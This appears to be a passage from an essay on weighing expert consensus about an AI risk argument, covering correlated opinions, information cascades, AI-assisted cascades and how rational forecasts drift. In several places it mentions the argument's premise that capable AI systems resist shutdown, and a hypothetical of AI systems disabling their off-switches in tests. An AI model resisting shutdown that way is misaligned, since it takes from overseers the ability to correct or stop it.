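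Measuring r is hard. It can't be estimated from a single vote on a single argument, because people who all agree may have copied one another or may all have seen that the argument is good. Jaksland suggests putting many questions to the same people and recording how often each pair agrees. This would help, but the rate of agreement depends on competence as well as dependence. Two independent people who are each right five times in six agree on 72% of questions with two possible answers, and so do two people who are each right 60% of the time if the correlation between them is 0.42.

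To separate the two, a researcher needs to see whether people make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. There are very few such questions for arguments about AI catastrophe. Most readers will have to guess r and should try both a low value and a high one. For the 150 adherents, a correlation of 0.05 gives an effective number of about 18, and 0.3 gives about three.

### How much dependence is too much?

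Some philosophers, including Kelly, think that a clear majority among philosophers is a reason to believe its view. Others, including Brandon Carey and Jonathan Matheson, reply that philosophers depend on one another too much for that. Jaksland noticed that neither side had estimated how much this dependence weakens the evidence. He calculated the lowest reliability a majority could have at a given average correlation, whatever form the dependence takes.

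Suppose again that each person interprets the evidence correctly 78.5% of the time. If nothing beyond the shared evidence linked their interpretations, the majority of 931 people would almost certainly interpret it correctly. With an average correlation of 0.1, Jaksland's formula guarantees only an 83% chance that the majority is correct, and at about 0.13 the guaranteed chance falls to 78.5%, the same as for one person. Adding people hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.1 the guaranteed chance is already 81% with 94 people.

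Jaksland concludes that when the correlation between members' opinions is below 0.1, a large group of fairly competent people will beat its average member by at least 5%. Above 0.15, the guaranteed advantage is at most 3%, however competent the members are. He thinks this should encourage people who trust majorities, since philosophers' opinions may be only weakly correlated. It could equally encourage sceptics, because 0.15 is not a high correlation for people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences. These figures are worst cases, so a real majority may do much better than Jaksland's formula guarantees, and may be reliable even above 0.15.

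He applies the method to a survey in which 75% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories describe the world as it is. Among the 94 specialists in philosophy of science, 60% did. The majority is much smaller among the specialists, but the reliability guaranteed by numbers is almost the same for both groups. An outsider would learn more by finding out why the specialists were less convinced than by surveying another thousand philosophers.

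### Signs of dependence

An outsider who cannot measure r can still look for things that push it up.

**Shared training** is often the easiest to check. Carey and Matheson mention philosophers who went to the same school, took the same classes and had the same adviser. For the shutdown argument, you can look in its adherents' CVs and acknowledgements for the courses they took, the fellowships they held and the people they thank. Two researchers who have never met may have learned the argument from the same person.

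**Shared funders** can bias a whole group in one direction. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The funding may have changed the conclusions, or companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Either way, ten favourable studies with company sponsors are weaker evidence than ten with unrelated sponsors. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, which outsiders would find hard to detect. It also helps to list who funds the argument's critics as well as its adherents.

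The same citations show where the support for a premise comes from. Suppose thirty papers state that capable AI systems will resist shutdown, and all cite the same two experiments. Together, the papers offer two pieces of experimental evidence, no matter how many authors accept the claim. Reading the cited works is also important, because a chain of references sometimes ends in a paper that asserts the claim without evidence.

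**Shared examples** suggest that people learned the argument from the same source. If fifteen of the twenty researchers explain it with a robot that cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, they have probably read the same text or talked to one another. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Two people may describe an experiment correctly because each read about it carefully, but if both give the same wrong date or misquotation, one probably copied the other or both copied a third person.

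None of these signs shows that an opinion is worthless. A researcher who learned the shutdown argument from a famous paper may have spent the following year trying to refute it. The reader can check whether supporters answer objections that aren't in the original paper, and whether any of them reached the argument from different evidence. A mathematician who proves a version of it and an engineer who sees AI systems disable their off-switches in tests share very little evidence. Jack Wright, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, distinguishes between deciding for oneself and having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they bring more varied criticism. If twenty people each work alone but were all trained to look for the same kind of flaw, they may all miss other kinds.

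Knowing who depends on whom can also recover information that a simple headcount loses. Suppose that 100 of the 150 adherents took the same course and have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, while the other 50 are independent of them and of each other. The average correlation across all 150 is about 0.22, which gives an effective number of four or five. But a reader who can tell the two groups apart can count the 100 as two opinions and the rest as 50, for a total of 52. Assuming that the 50 are completely independent is optimistic. If their correlation with one another were 0.1, they would count as eight or nine opinions, and the total would be about ten. If the 100 course graduates all took up the argument after 2023, the tripling in support has added two independent opinions.

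## Check for an information cascade

The 150 adherents accepted the shutdown argument one after another, and those who came late could see who had already accepted it. A single average correlation doesn't account for this order. An information cascade begins when latecomers follow the others regardless of what their own examination suggests. New adherents then add no evidence, so a following of thousands can rest on the judgement of the first two.

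The economist Abhijit Banerjee worked out how this can happen in a 1992 paper on herd behaviour. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently built a simpler model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Their model is easy to follow one person at a time.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to accept the shutdown argument. Each starts with even odds that the argument is sound, examines it alone, and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers decided but not their signals, and anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced tosses a coin.

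Asha goes first. She has only her own signal, so she accepts the argument if the signal is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

Bram can work out Asha's signal from her decision. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Asha and Bram both accepted the argument, but Cleo, who comes third, examined it and got an unfavourable signal. If the argument is sound, Asha accepts with probability 0.7. Bram then accepts with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for a favourable signal plus 0.15 for an unfavourable signal followed by a coin toss that leads him to accept. Both accept with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If the argument is unsound, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Their two acceptances therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 3.05, and Cleo's signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or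 about 0.43. Multiplying them gives 1.3, so Cleo should think the argument 57% likely to be sound, and she accepts it despite her own finding.

Cleo would have accepted the argument whatever her signal, so the next person learns nothing from her decision. That person faces the same choice as Cleo, and so does everyone afterwards. If Asha and Bram had both rejected the argument, then by the same reasoning everyone after them would have rejected it too. If they had disagreed, their decisions would have cancelled out, and Cleo would have decided as if she were first.

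For a sound argument, the first two people start a correct cascade with probability 0.595, a wrong one with probability 0.195, and none with probability 0.21. If no cascade has started, the next pair has the same chances, so the probability that none has started after ten people is about 1 in 2,500. About 75% of the cascades that eventually form are correct (0.595/0.79), and 25% are wrong.

The group may hold hundreds of signals that together would be enough to answer the question, but nearly all of them stay private, even though nobody in the model is foolish or dishonest.

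### What a thousand adherents are worth

A reader who sees a thousand people in a row accept the argument learns no more than from the first two acceptances, so the likelihood ratio is still about 3, which would raise the reader's probability from 20% to 43%. Seeing one person accept the argument after examining it independently would have raised it to 37%.

| Accuracy of each person's own examination | Chance that the eventual cascade is right | Likelihood ratio of one person who examined the argument alone | Likelihood ratio of a thousand adherents in a cascade |
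|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 86% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 94% | 9.0 | 15.5 |

If each person's own judgment is right 60% of the time, a thousand adherents in a cascade would raise a reader's confidence in the argument from 20% to only 30%, while ten people who accepted it after examining it independently would raise it to 94%.

The outcome depends heavily on who goes first. Everybody accepts the argument if two favourable signals come before two unfavourable ones, and rejects it if the order is reversed. A slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. Suppose Asha is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it. Bram then defers to her whenever they disagree, so the whole line follows Asha and is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. In their later survey of the field, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy. According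 to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior. A workshop on the shutdown argument could similarly collect the students' views before the famous professor speaks.

Another problem is that signature lists and citation counts leave out the people who declined. The survey describes a model in which people see only how many others have accepted a claim and don't know how many have already decided. A cascade of rejection cannot start in this model because nobody can see a rejection. In a large population, a cascade of acceptance eventually starts whether or not the claim is true, so the cascade is not evidence about the claim's truth. People who know roughly how late they are deciding can infer more, because a short list after many years suggests that many people declined.

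### What prevents or breaks a cascade

**Finer choices** reveal more of each person's evidence. If everyone announced an exact probability, each announcement would reveal something about the speaker's private signal, and the group would keep learning. But a few extra options are not always enough. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' example, people choose a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true), with a penalty equal to the square of their error. If the options are 0, ½ and 1, and signals are right 70% of the time, the first person expects a penalty of 0.3 from following the signal and 0.25 from choosing ½. The first person therefore chooses ½ whatever the signal, which reveals nothing, so everyone after does the same. An "unsure" box on a survey could have this effect if people dislike being confidently wrong. Going from three options to five cuts the typical error of the final choice from 0.5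 to less than 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three.

People in Banerjee's model can choose any number between 0 and 1, and the model still produces cascades on wrong numbers. Only an exactly correct choice is rewarded, so copying a number that might be exactly right is better than adjusting it slightly.

**Very strong private evidence** can overturn any run. If the next person always has some chance of finding evidence that outweighs everything before it, people eventually settle on the truth, though it may take a very long time. Heawood's refutation of Kempe was such evidence.

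Looking for that evidence takes time, however. In the simple model, if examining the argument takes even a little effort, only Asha does it. Bram copies her because examining it himself could at best give him a reason to toss a coin, which would make him no more likely to be right. Everyone else copies too, so the group's opinion is exactly as good as Asha's. This result is worrying for the shutdown argument, because it takes months to examine properly but only a minute to repeat.

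**Visible reasons** keep a cascade from hiding evidence if people publish everything they found. In conversation, though, people tend to give one or two reasons and leave out those they heard from others. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that wrong cascades can still form and last forever when each person learns the private signal of the person immediately before them, because a long enough run of identical choices outweighs two signals.

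**New public evidence** can break a cascade because the cascade rests on little evidence. Even a public finding slightly weaker than one person's private signal is enough to make the next person consult their own evidence again. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for signals that are right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public finding per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

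The 1992 paper gives a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could choose a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None used it in 1945, and 60% did in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse. The growers who planted it in 1947 may have known a lot about its yield, but their numbers were poor evidence about its taste, which nobody had yet examined.

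A cascade can also break when the right choice hasn't changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the right choice is redrawn at random after the hundredth person. The right choice then has a 5% chance of changing, but the group's choice has a more than 9% chance of changing, because the possibility of a change leads people to rely on their own signals again. The shutdown argument depends partly on what current AI systems are like, so a new generation of systems could change the argument's support in the same way, even if those systems behave exactly as the argument assumed.

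### Can beliefs cascade as well as choices?

The model is about actions such as planting a crop, but accepting an argument means believing it, and belief comes in degrees. Cleo is 57% confident after an unfavourable signal and would have been 88% confident after a favourable one. If she told people her exact confidence, they could work out which signal she had received, and no cascade would start.

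Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that stated beliefs can still cascade, because people seldom give exact figures and instead say that a film is good or that a candidate will win. If Cleo says only "I think the argument is sound", her statement carries no more information than an acceptance in the original model, and the mathematics is identical. By this reasoning, a public list of researchers who endorse the shutdown argument is more vulnerable to a cascade than a series of published probabilities with the working shown.

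Citations are a coarse form of communication too, since an author who writes "it is well established that" and adds a reference rarely says how sure they are or whether they read the original. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how citations had given authority to the claim that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations among them that bore on the claim. Of these citations, 636 supported it and 21 were critical.

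The original data were much less one-sided. Four papers whose data supported the claim received 94% of the citations to original data, while six whose data weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%. Most of the growth came from papers with no data on the question, and some authors cited an earlier hypothesis as if it were a finding. Greenberg found the same citation habits in applications for public research grants.

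Bikhchandani and colleagues cite this study as evidence of how unfounded claims spread. It is good evidence of that, but it fits the cascade model badly in one respect. A cascade should be fragile, yet the claim spread despite six contrary papers that were available to anyone who looked. The researchers who repeated the claim either did not look or chose not to cite what they found, so selective citation probably explains more of the spread than rational imitation does. In either case, tracing citations back to the original data should include checking whether contrary results get cited too.

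### What people do in the laboratory

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with students and two urns. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from. A correct guess earned two dollars. Each draw was therefore a private signal that was right two thirds of the time.

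In one version of the experiment, early announcements leaned far enough one way to make a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. Students abandoned their own evidence to follow others, often when that was sensible. Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and also found substantial cascades in a variation that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. The 2021 survey mentions a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which professional traders also followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

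But people follow others less readily than the model predicts. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 such experiments and picked out the situations where the results showed that participants would have done better to follow the others than their own signal. In those situations they earned 53% of the money available, hardly more than they would have earned by tossing a coin. The average participant abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, whereas a perfectly rational player would do so as soon as the odds passed one to one.

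This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps everybody who comes later. In the example with 70% signals, Cleo's odds were only 1.3 to one, so someone with Weizsäcker's threshold would have trusted her own signal. Suppose Bram is stubborn too, and follows his own signal instead of tossing a coin. Two acceptances then reveal two favourable signals, with a combined likelihood ratio of 5.4. Cleo's odds rise to 2.3 to one, just enough to make her follow. The resulting cascade is right 84% of the time, compared with 75% in the original model.

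Anderson and Holt's lines of six people were too short to show whether cascades last. In an experiment published in 2007, Jacob Goeree, Thomas Palfrey and colleagues used lines of 20 and 40 people, with signals that were right five or six times in nine. Cascades kept collapsing and forming again, although the model predicts that a cascade never ends once it starts. When a cascade changed direction, it went from wrong to right more often than the reverse.

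People sometimes follow their own signal when, in the basic model, they would follow the crowd. If signals are right two thirds of the time, two thirds of the people in a wrong cascade hold a signal against it, compared with one third in a correct cascade. People therefore defect from wrong cascades more often. So a cascade that has survived many opportunities to break is better evidence than it would be in the basic model, as long as people were free to defect.

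The laboratory results also show why a cascade is hard to identify from the outside. People may all make the same choice while still paying attention to their own evidence, which hasn't been strong enough to change their minds. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, distinguished this behavior from a cascade by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. A survey that records only whether people accept the shutdown argument can't distinguish them.

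Outside the laboratory, people may make the opposite mistake and treat each earlier adherent's view as an independent judgement, although many adherents were following one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which people who double-count in this way grow more certain as more people adopt a view, even if the view is wrong. The group can then become too confident for modest new evidence to change its view. Urn experiments do little to reveal this mistake, because participants know exactly which earlier choices each person saw.

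### Conformity can look like a cascade

People in a cascade follow others whose choices seem informative. People may also conform because disagreement is unpleasant or bad for their career. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, point out that the two motives can produce very similar behaviour. They note that in an experiment by Solomon Asch, people went along with their peers' obviously wrong judgement about 30% of the time.

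One difference is in what people privately believe. Cleo, who followed Asha and Bram, thinks the argument is more likely sound than not. Charles Maitland, physician to the English aristocrat Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, had supervised her son's inoculation against smallpox in Turkey in the early eighteenth century and knew that it worked. But back in England, he hesitated to perform the procedure in front of his colleagues. Anyone who judged English physicians' views by their practices would have counted him as an opponent.

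A cascade with a million followers is as easy to break as one with ten, because it still rests on the first few decisions. Social pressure, by contrast, gets stronger as more people join, and so do practical advantages, such as the jobs and collaborators available to researchers who work on a popular argument. If support for an argument barely moves when contrary evidence appears, social pressure or practical advantage is a better explanation than a rational cascade. Another possible explanation is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people hear it more often.

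Confidential questions can help separate these cases. If 15% of researchers endorse the shutdown argument in public but only 8% do so anonymously, some of the public support is conformity. If the figures match, a cascade is still possible, because people in a cascade believe what they say.

### When many people ask the same AI system

A researcher who has only one afternoon may well ask an AI system to assess the shutdown argument. If a hundred researchers ask the same system, they may get much the same answer, and each may then endorse the argument as their own conclusion. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds this possibility to the 1992 model. Each person in the sequence has a fixed probability of being an AI user. All AI users receive the same signal, while everyone else receives their own. Observers can see what people decide but not whether they used AI.

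Repeated use of one signal makes long runs of identical choices more likely. But sensible observers know this, so they discount the runs and rely on their own evidence for longer. Which of these two effects is stronger depends on how accurate the AI system is and how many people use it.

If the AI signal is less accurate than an individual's own examination, AI users soon start following the crowd, and the shared signal never becomes public. If more than half of people use AI, wrong cascades are then more likely than in the 1992 model. If only a few do, and people break ties by tossing a coin, wrong cascades are slightly less likely than in that model, because independent people are unsure what a run of identical choices means and keep thinking for themselves.

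A very accurate AI system has a different effect. Suppose that individuals are right 70% of the time and the AI system 90%. An AI user whose advice from the system contradicts the run will break it, however long it is, and so reveal that advice. From then on, the system's advice decides the outcome. The group is therefore wrong 10% of the time, the same as the AI system, no matter how many people use it. This is a big improvement on 25%, but a reader who has already asked the same system learns nothing more from which way the crowd went.

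Between these cases, a more accurate AI system can make a wrong cascade more likely. When individuals are right 70% of the time and one person in ten uses AI, Wang finds that, at some levels of AI accuracy, a slight improvement raises the chance of a wrong cascade by three or four percentage points. The improvement changes how many more decisions it takes for the group to stop learning.

In the model, every AI user receives the same signal. Real users ask different questions of several different systems, so the answers they get will be less alike, and Wang lists imperfect correlation as future work. The discount also depends on observers knowing how common AI use is. If they mistake a hundred AI-assisted endorsements for a hundred separate examinations, the runs still form faster, but observers don't discount them. When adherents explain how they reached their view, it is now worth asking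 whether they consulted an AI system, which one, and whether they had formed an opinion first.

### Three questions about the later adherents

In the imagined survey, 100 people accepted the shutdown argument between 2023 and 2026. The reader can't reconstruct the order in which they decided, but interviewing a few of them or reading some of what they wrote could help a lot in checking for a cascade.

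To find out whether new adherents examined the argument, a reader can ask them what they had read when they accepted it, which step they found weakest, and whose opinions they already knew. Suppose an argument gains 100 adherents, and of 20 chosen at random, 15 had read only a summary and mainly trusted colleagues who accepted it. Then roughly 75 of the 100 were following others, and their support adds little or no evidence that the argument is true. It is worth checking whether the other 25 or so share courses, funders or sources.

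**Could they have rejected it?** An examination counts only if an unfavourable result would have changed the person's answer. Someone who examined the argument after taking a job at an organisation founded on it may not have had that freedom. The best sign that people could reject the argument is that some in the same position did. Their number also matters, since each rejection cancels an acceptance. If the 25 examiners and their opponents worked separately and are each right 60% of the time, a reader who started at 20% would move to 65% if there were 20 rejections, but to 3% if there were 30.

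**Did support respond to contrary evidence?** One test is to compare support before and after a dated event, such as an experiment in which capable AI systems with clear goals let people switch them off. Modest evidence is more useful here than a decisive refutation, which would move both people who had examined the argument carefully and people who had followed others. A large drop after a weak result suggests a cascade. A small drop, with adherents explaining which premise they now doubt, suggests that they had examined the argument. If support doesn't change, adherents may have had good reasons to dismiss the result, so it helps to read what they wrote about it. If they never mention it, their number is poor evidence for the argument.

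If no such event has happened yet, you can ask supporters now what result would make them give up the argument, and keep their answers until such an event happens.

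## Work out what the trend adds to the current level

Suppose two arguments about AI risk each have the support of 30% of AI researchers. One had 10% three years ago and is still gaining, while the other has stood at 30% for a decade. Today's figure already includes everyone who joined the rising argument, so the fact that it seems to be winning isn't in itself a reason to think better of it, though many people would. The rise is extra evidence only if the reader can learn from it where support is heading, and why.

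If researchers are still catching up with good evidence, today's 30% support understates the case for the argument. If support is rising only because more of them are hearing about the argument, the rise adds very little to what the 30% already shows. Knowing how a rational person's beliefs should change over time helps to tell these cases apart.

### How far a rational person can expect to change their mind

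A bag holds two coins, a fair one and one with heads on both sides. You draw one at random, so there is a 50% chance that it is the two-headed coin. Before you toss it, you can work out how each result would change that probability. There is a 75% chance of heads, which would raise the probability that the coin is two-headed to 2/3, and a 25% chance of tails, which would lower it to zero. The average of these two future probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 50%, which is where you started.

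A coherent reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which is called the martingale property. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise their current probability.

Suppose someone gives the shutdown argument a 10% chance of being sound, but thinks there is an even chance that they will give it 30% or more in five years. Even if they would otherwise end up at zero, their expected future estimate is at least 15%. So they should either raise their current estimate to at least 15% or accept that they are less likely to be persuaded than they thought. In general, the chance that your probability will ever grow to x times its present size can't be more than 1/x, so someone at 10% can give at most a one-in-three chance to ever reaching 30%.

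### Carlsmith on foreseeable alarm

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how many people who had not feared an AI catastrophe become much more worried when a company releases a new model, such as GPT-4, and they find it better than the last one. This makes sense for anyone who didn't expect AI to improve so fast. But Carlsmith had expected it, at least in the abstract, and still felt alarmed when he tried the new models. People have little reason to change their minds when they see only what they confidently expected.

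Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable, and you would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your probability of catastrophe should then already be 42%. If you say 15% now and expect to say 50% on the day of the release, you are making a mistake you could correct today.

Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would think catastrophe only about 8% likely if such systems arrived. On reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

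The correction makes sense only if you trust your later judgement. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem likelier once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance.

Carlsmith's reasoning also applies to people who say they will worry about AI once the experts do. Suppose a reader gives the shutdown argument a 20% chance of being right, would raise that to 50% if half of AI researchers accepted it, and thinks there is a 70% chance that they will. The reader should then already be at 35% or more. Anyone who finds 35% too high must either doubt that the researchers will accept the argument or give their acceptance less weight.

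Carlsmith allowed exceptions. Suppose you are on a river boat, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign will tell you so after one mile. You therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and becoming more worried, even though you will probably survive. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but a catastrophe from it unlikely is in a similar position, and can expect to worry more as the technology approaches. But the missing sign raises the risk only from 8% to 10%, so it can't explain a passenger's estimate jumping to 50%. Sometimes such a jump happens because the old estimate was wrong, and he advised against defending an old number for consistency.

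### Why rational forecasts often drift one way

Yudkowsky suggested that a good reasoner's beliefs should move at random, while other people's move in predictable directions. Gregory Lewis replied in 2022 that careful forecasts often drift, and that the martingale property allows this. The property requires the average of your possible future beliefs, weighted by probability, to equal your current belief, but it doesn't require upward and downward changes to be equally likely.

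If the coin in your hand is the two-headed one, repeated tosses take your probability from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. Each of these rises was more likely than not. At 80%, for instance, the next toss has a 90% chance of raising it to 89% and a 10% chance of dropping it to zero, which average out to 80%. Jumping ahead to 94% would be overconfident, because you would be counting tosses that haven't happened.

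Lewis gave two everyday examples. The probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, such as the death of a head of state by December, should shrink a little each day it doesn't happen. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election, the next piece of news is more likely to be good for that candidate than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, the average stays at 60%.

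So a run of upward revisions is weak evidence that anyone reasoned badly. For the same reason, a crowd's move towards a position that someone took years earlier is weak evidence of that person's foresight. Lewis imagined a crowd that gives a 90% chance to each of ten events, nine of which happen, and a rival who gives each a 99% chance. The crowd moves towards the rival nine times, but the rival scores worse overall because the tenth event doesn't happen.

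A proper check averages the change in belief across many questions. *Martingale Score* (2025) does this for AI language models, testing whether a model's starting probability predicts how its belief will change as it reasons. A rational reasoner's starting probability would not predict the change. If high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is reinforcing what it already believed. The same test would work on a panel of researchers.

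### Why a group can drift when its members reason well

There is less reason to expect a group's average belief to have the martingale property than any one member's belief, because no single person holds the average. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, mentions two explanations economists give for why averages move slowly.

The first is sticky information, which means that people check the news only now and then. Suppose a new experiment should raise people's probability from 10% to 30%, and every six months half of those who haven't heard of it find out. The average will be 20% after six months, 25% after a year and 27.5% after eighteen months. Each person updates once, by the right amount, yet anyone could predict the path of the average.

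The second is noisy information, where everyone pays attention but each person sees only part of the evidence. Suppose ten researchers start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each moves to 60%, so the average is 60%, but their combined evidence would justify 98%. The average will rise as they share what they found. An observer who knows that they worked separately can move to 98% immediately, but if all ten had read the same report, 60% would be right.

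Coibion and Gorodnichenko's *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008) measured the delay in three surveys of economic forecasts. After a shock to the economy, the error in the average forecast took six months to a year to halve. Their *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015) found similar delays among professional forecasters. Scientific communities can take decades, partly because their norms exclude evidence that an individual could reasonably use, as a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence argues.

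People don't always update their beliefs too slowly, though. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of sixteen different strengths. People updated too little after signals that were right more than about 64% of the time, and too much after weaker ones. They treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed the same pattern. If AI researchers are similar, support will probably keep moving after a decisive experiment, but may fall back after a run of minor news stories.

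People can mistakenly see a trend in only two figures. In the five studies in *Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015), people who saw an expert revise a forecast once, for example of landslide risk, expected the next revision to go the same way. A reader of the imagined survey could easily make the same mistake and assume that 25% comes next after 5% in 2023 and 15% in 2026.

It makes sense to change your view before the rest of a group does when you know which piece of evidence is spreading, can see how the people who examined it responded, and have reason to think the others will respond the same way. If you don't know which evidence is spreading, you are only assuming that the trend will continue.

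Repeated answers from the same people can show whether a group is catching up with shared news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 members of its LEAP panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale where electricity scores 8. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. But 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. If everyone had been slowly absorbing the same news, few should have moved sharply down.

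### When only exposure is growing

An argument can gain supporters for years without anyone discovering anything new about it. In the next table, the share of all researchers who accept an argument is the share who have examined it multiplied by the share of those examiners who accept it.

| | Examined it, 2023 → 2026 | Accept it, among those who examined it | Accept it, among all researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
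| Growing exposure | 20% → 60% | 50% → 50% | 10% → 30% |
| Changing minds | 60% → 60% | 17% → 50% | 10% → 30% |
| Steady | 60% → 60% | 50% → 50% | 30% → 30% |

The first and third arguments deserve about the same confidence in 2026, since half of the people who examined each one accepted it. A reader who knew the 50% figure in 2023 could have predicted the first argument's growth and should not count that growth as further evidence. But the first people to look at an argument are often those most inclined to like it, so a steady acceptance rate as the argument reaches everyone else counts slightly in its favour. Something changed the minds of people who already knew the second argument, and it is worth finding out what.

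Exposure also produces a characteristic curve. In the simplest model of contagion, every adherent talks to a fixed number of people a year, and each person who hears the argument and doesn't yet accept it has a fixed chance of taking it up. If p is the share of researchers who accept it, c the number of people each adherent talks to and q the chance of persuading one of them, support grows at the rate

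c × q × p × (1 − p)

Support follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first because few people are spreading the argument, fastest when half the population accepts it, and slowly again when hardly anyone is left to persuade. With c × q = 0.4, support starting at 5% reaches 15% after three years, 37% after six, 66% after nine and 86% after twelve.

In this model, an argument's truth can affect the curve only through q, since people may be harder to persuade of an unsound argument. But the curve depends only on the product c × q. If adherents mention a sound argument to two people a year and persuade one listener in five, the product is 0.4. If they mention an unsound but entertaining argument to eight people a year and persuade one in twenty, the product is also 0.4, so the two curves are identical. Accelerating support doesn't suggest that an argument is getting stronger, nor does slowing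 support suggest that critics have found a flaw.

The level at which support stops growing can be more useful than the growth itself. In the simple model, everybody eventually accepts the argument because people who turn it down can always hear it again. If some people examine it once and reject it for good, support levels off before it reaches everyone. An argument that levels off at 30% after everyone has examined it has failed to persuade the other 70%, which nobody could have known while support was still growing.

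### The forecasts that kept rising

Forecasts of AI progress have repeatedly needed revision in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

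Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, and in August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI systems had passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

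Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also underestimated how quickly test scores rise once they begin to move. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

The first reason is respectable. When two trends are possible, it is sensible to forecast something between them. If the fast trend continues, that forecast will be too low on every question at once. Because the misses share one cause, ten of them should count as roughly one.

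Forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022 as well as in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. An observer who noticed the first miss had some reason to expect faster progress than the consensus did. The tournament's participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not generally too cautious about technology.

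All of these forecasts concerned what AI systems can do. The shutdown argument also depends on a claim about what capable systems will want, which a mathematics score doesn't test. Fast progress can still raise the probability of a catastrophe by a given date. If the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2035 rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives stays at 10%, the overall chance rises from 5% to 8%. All of that increase comes from timing, and the argument is as sound as it was before.

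The tournament gives little support for trusting people more about the danger because they foresaw the progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their estimates of existential risk.

### A tally of findings

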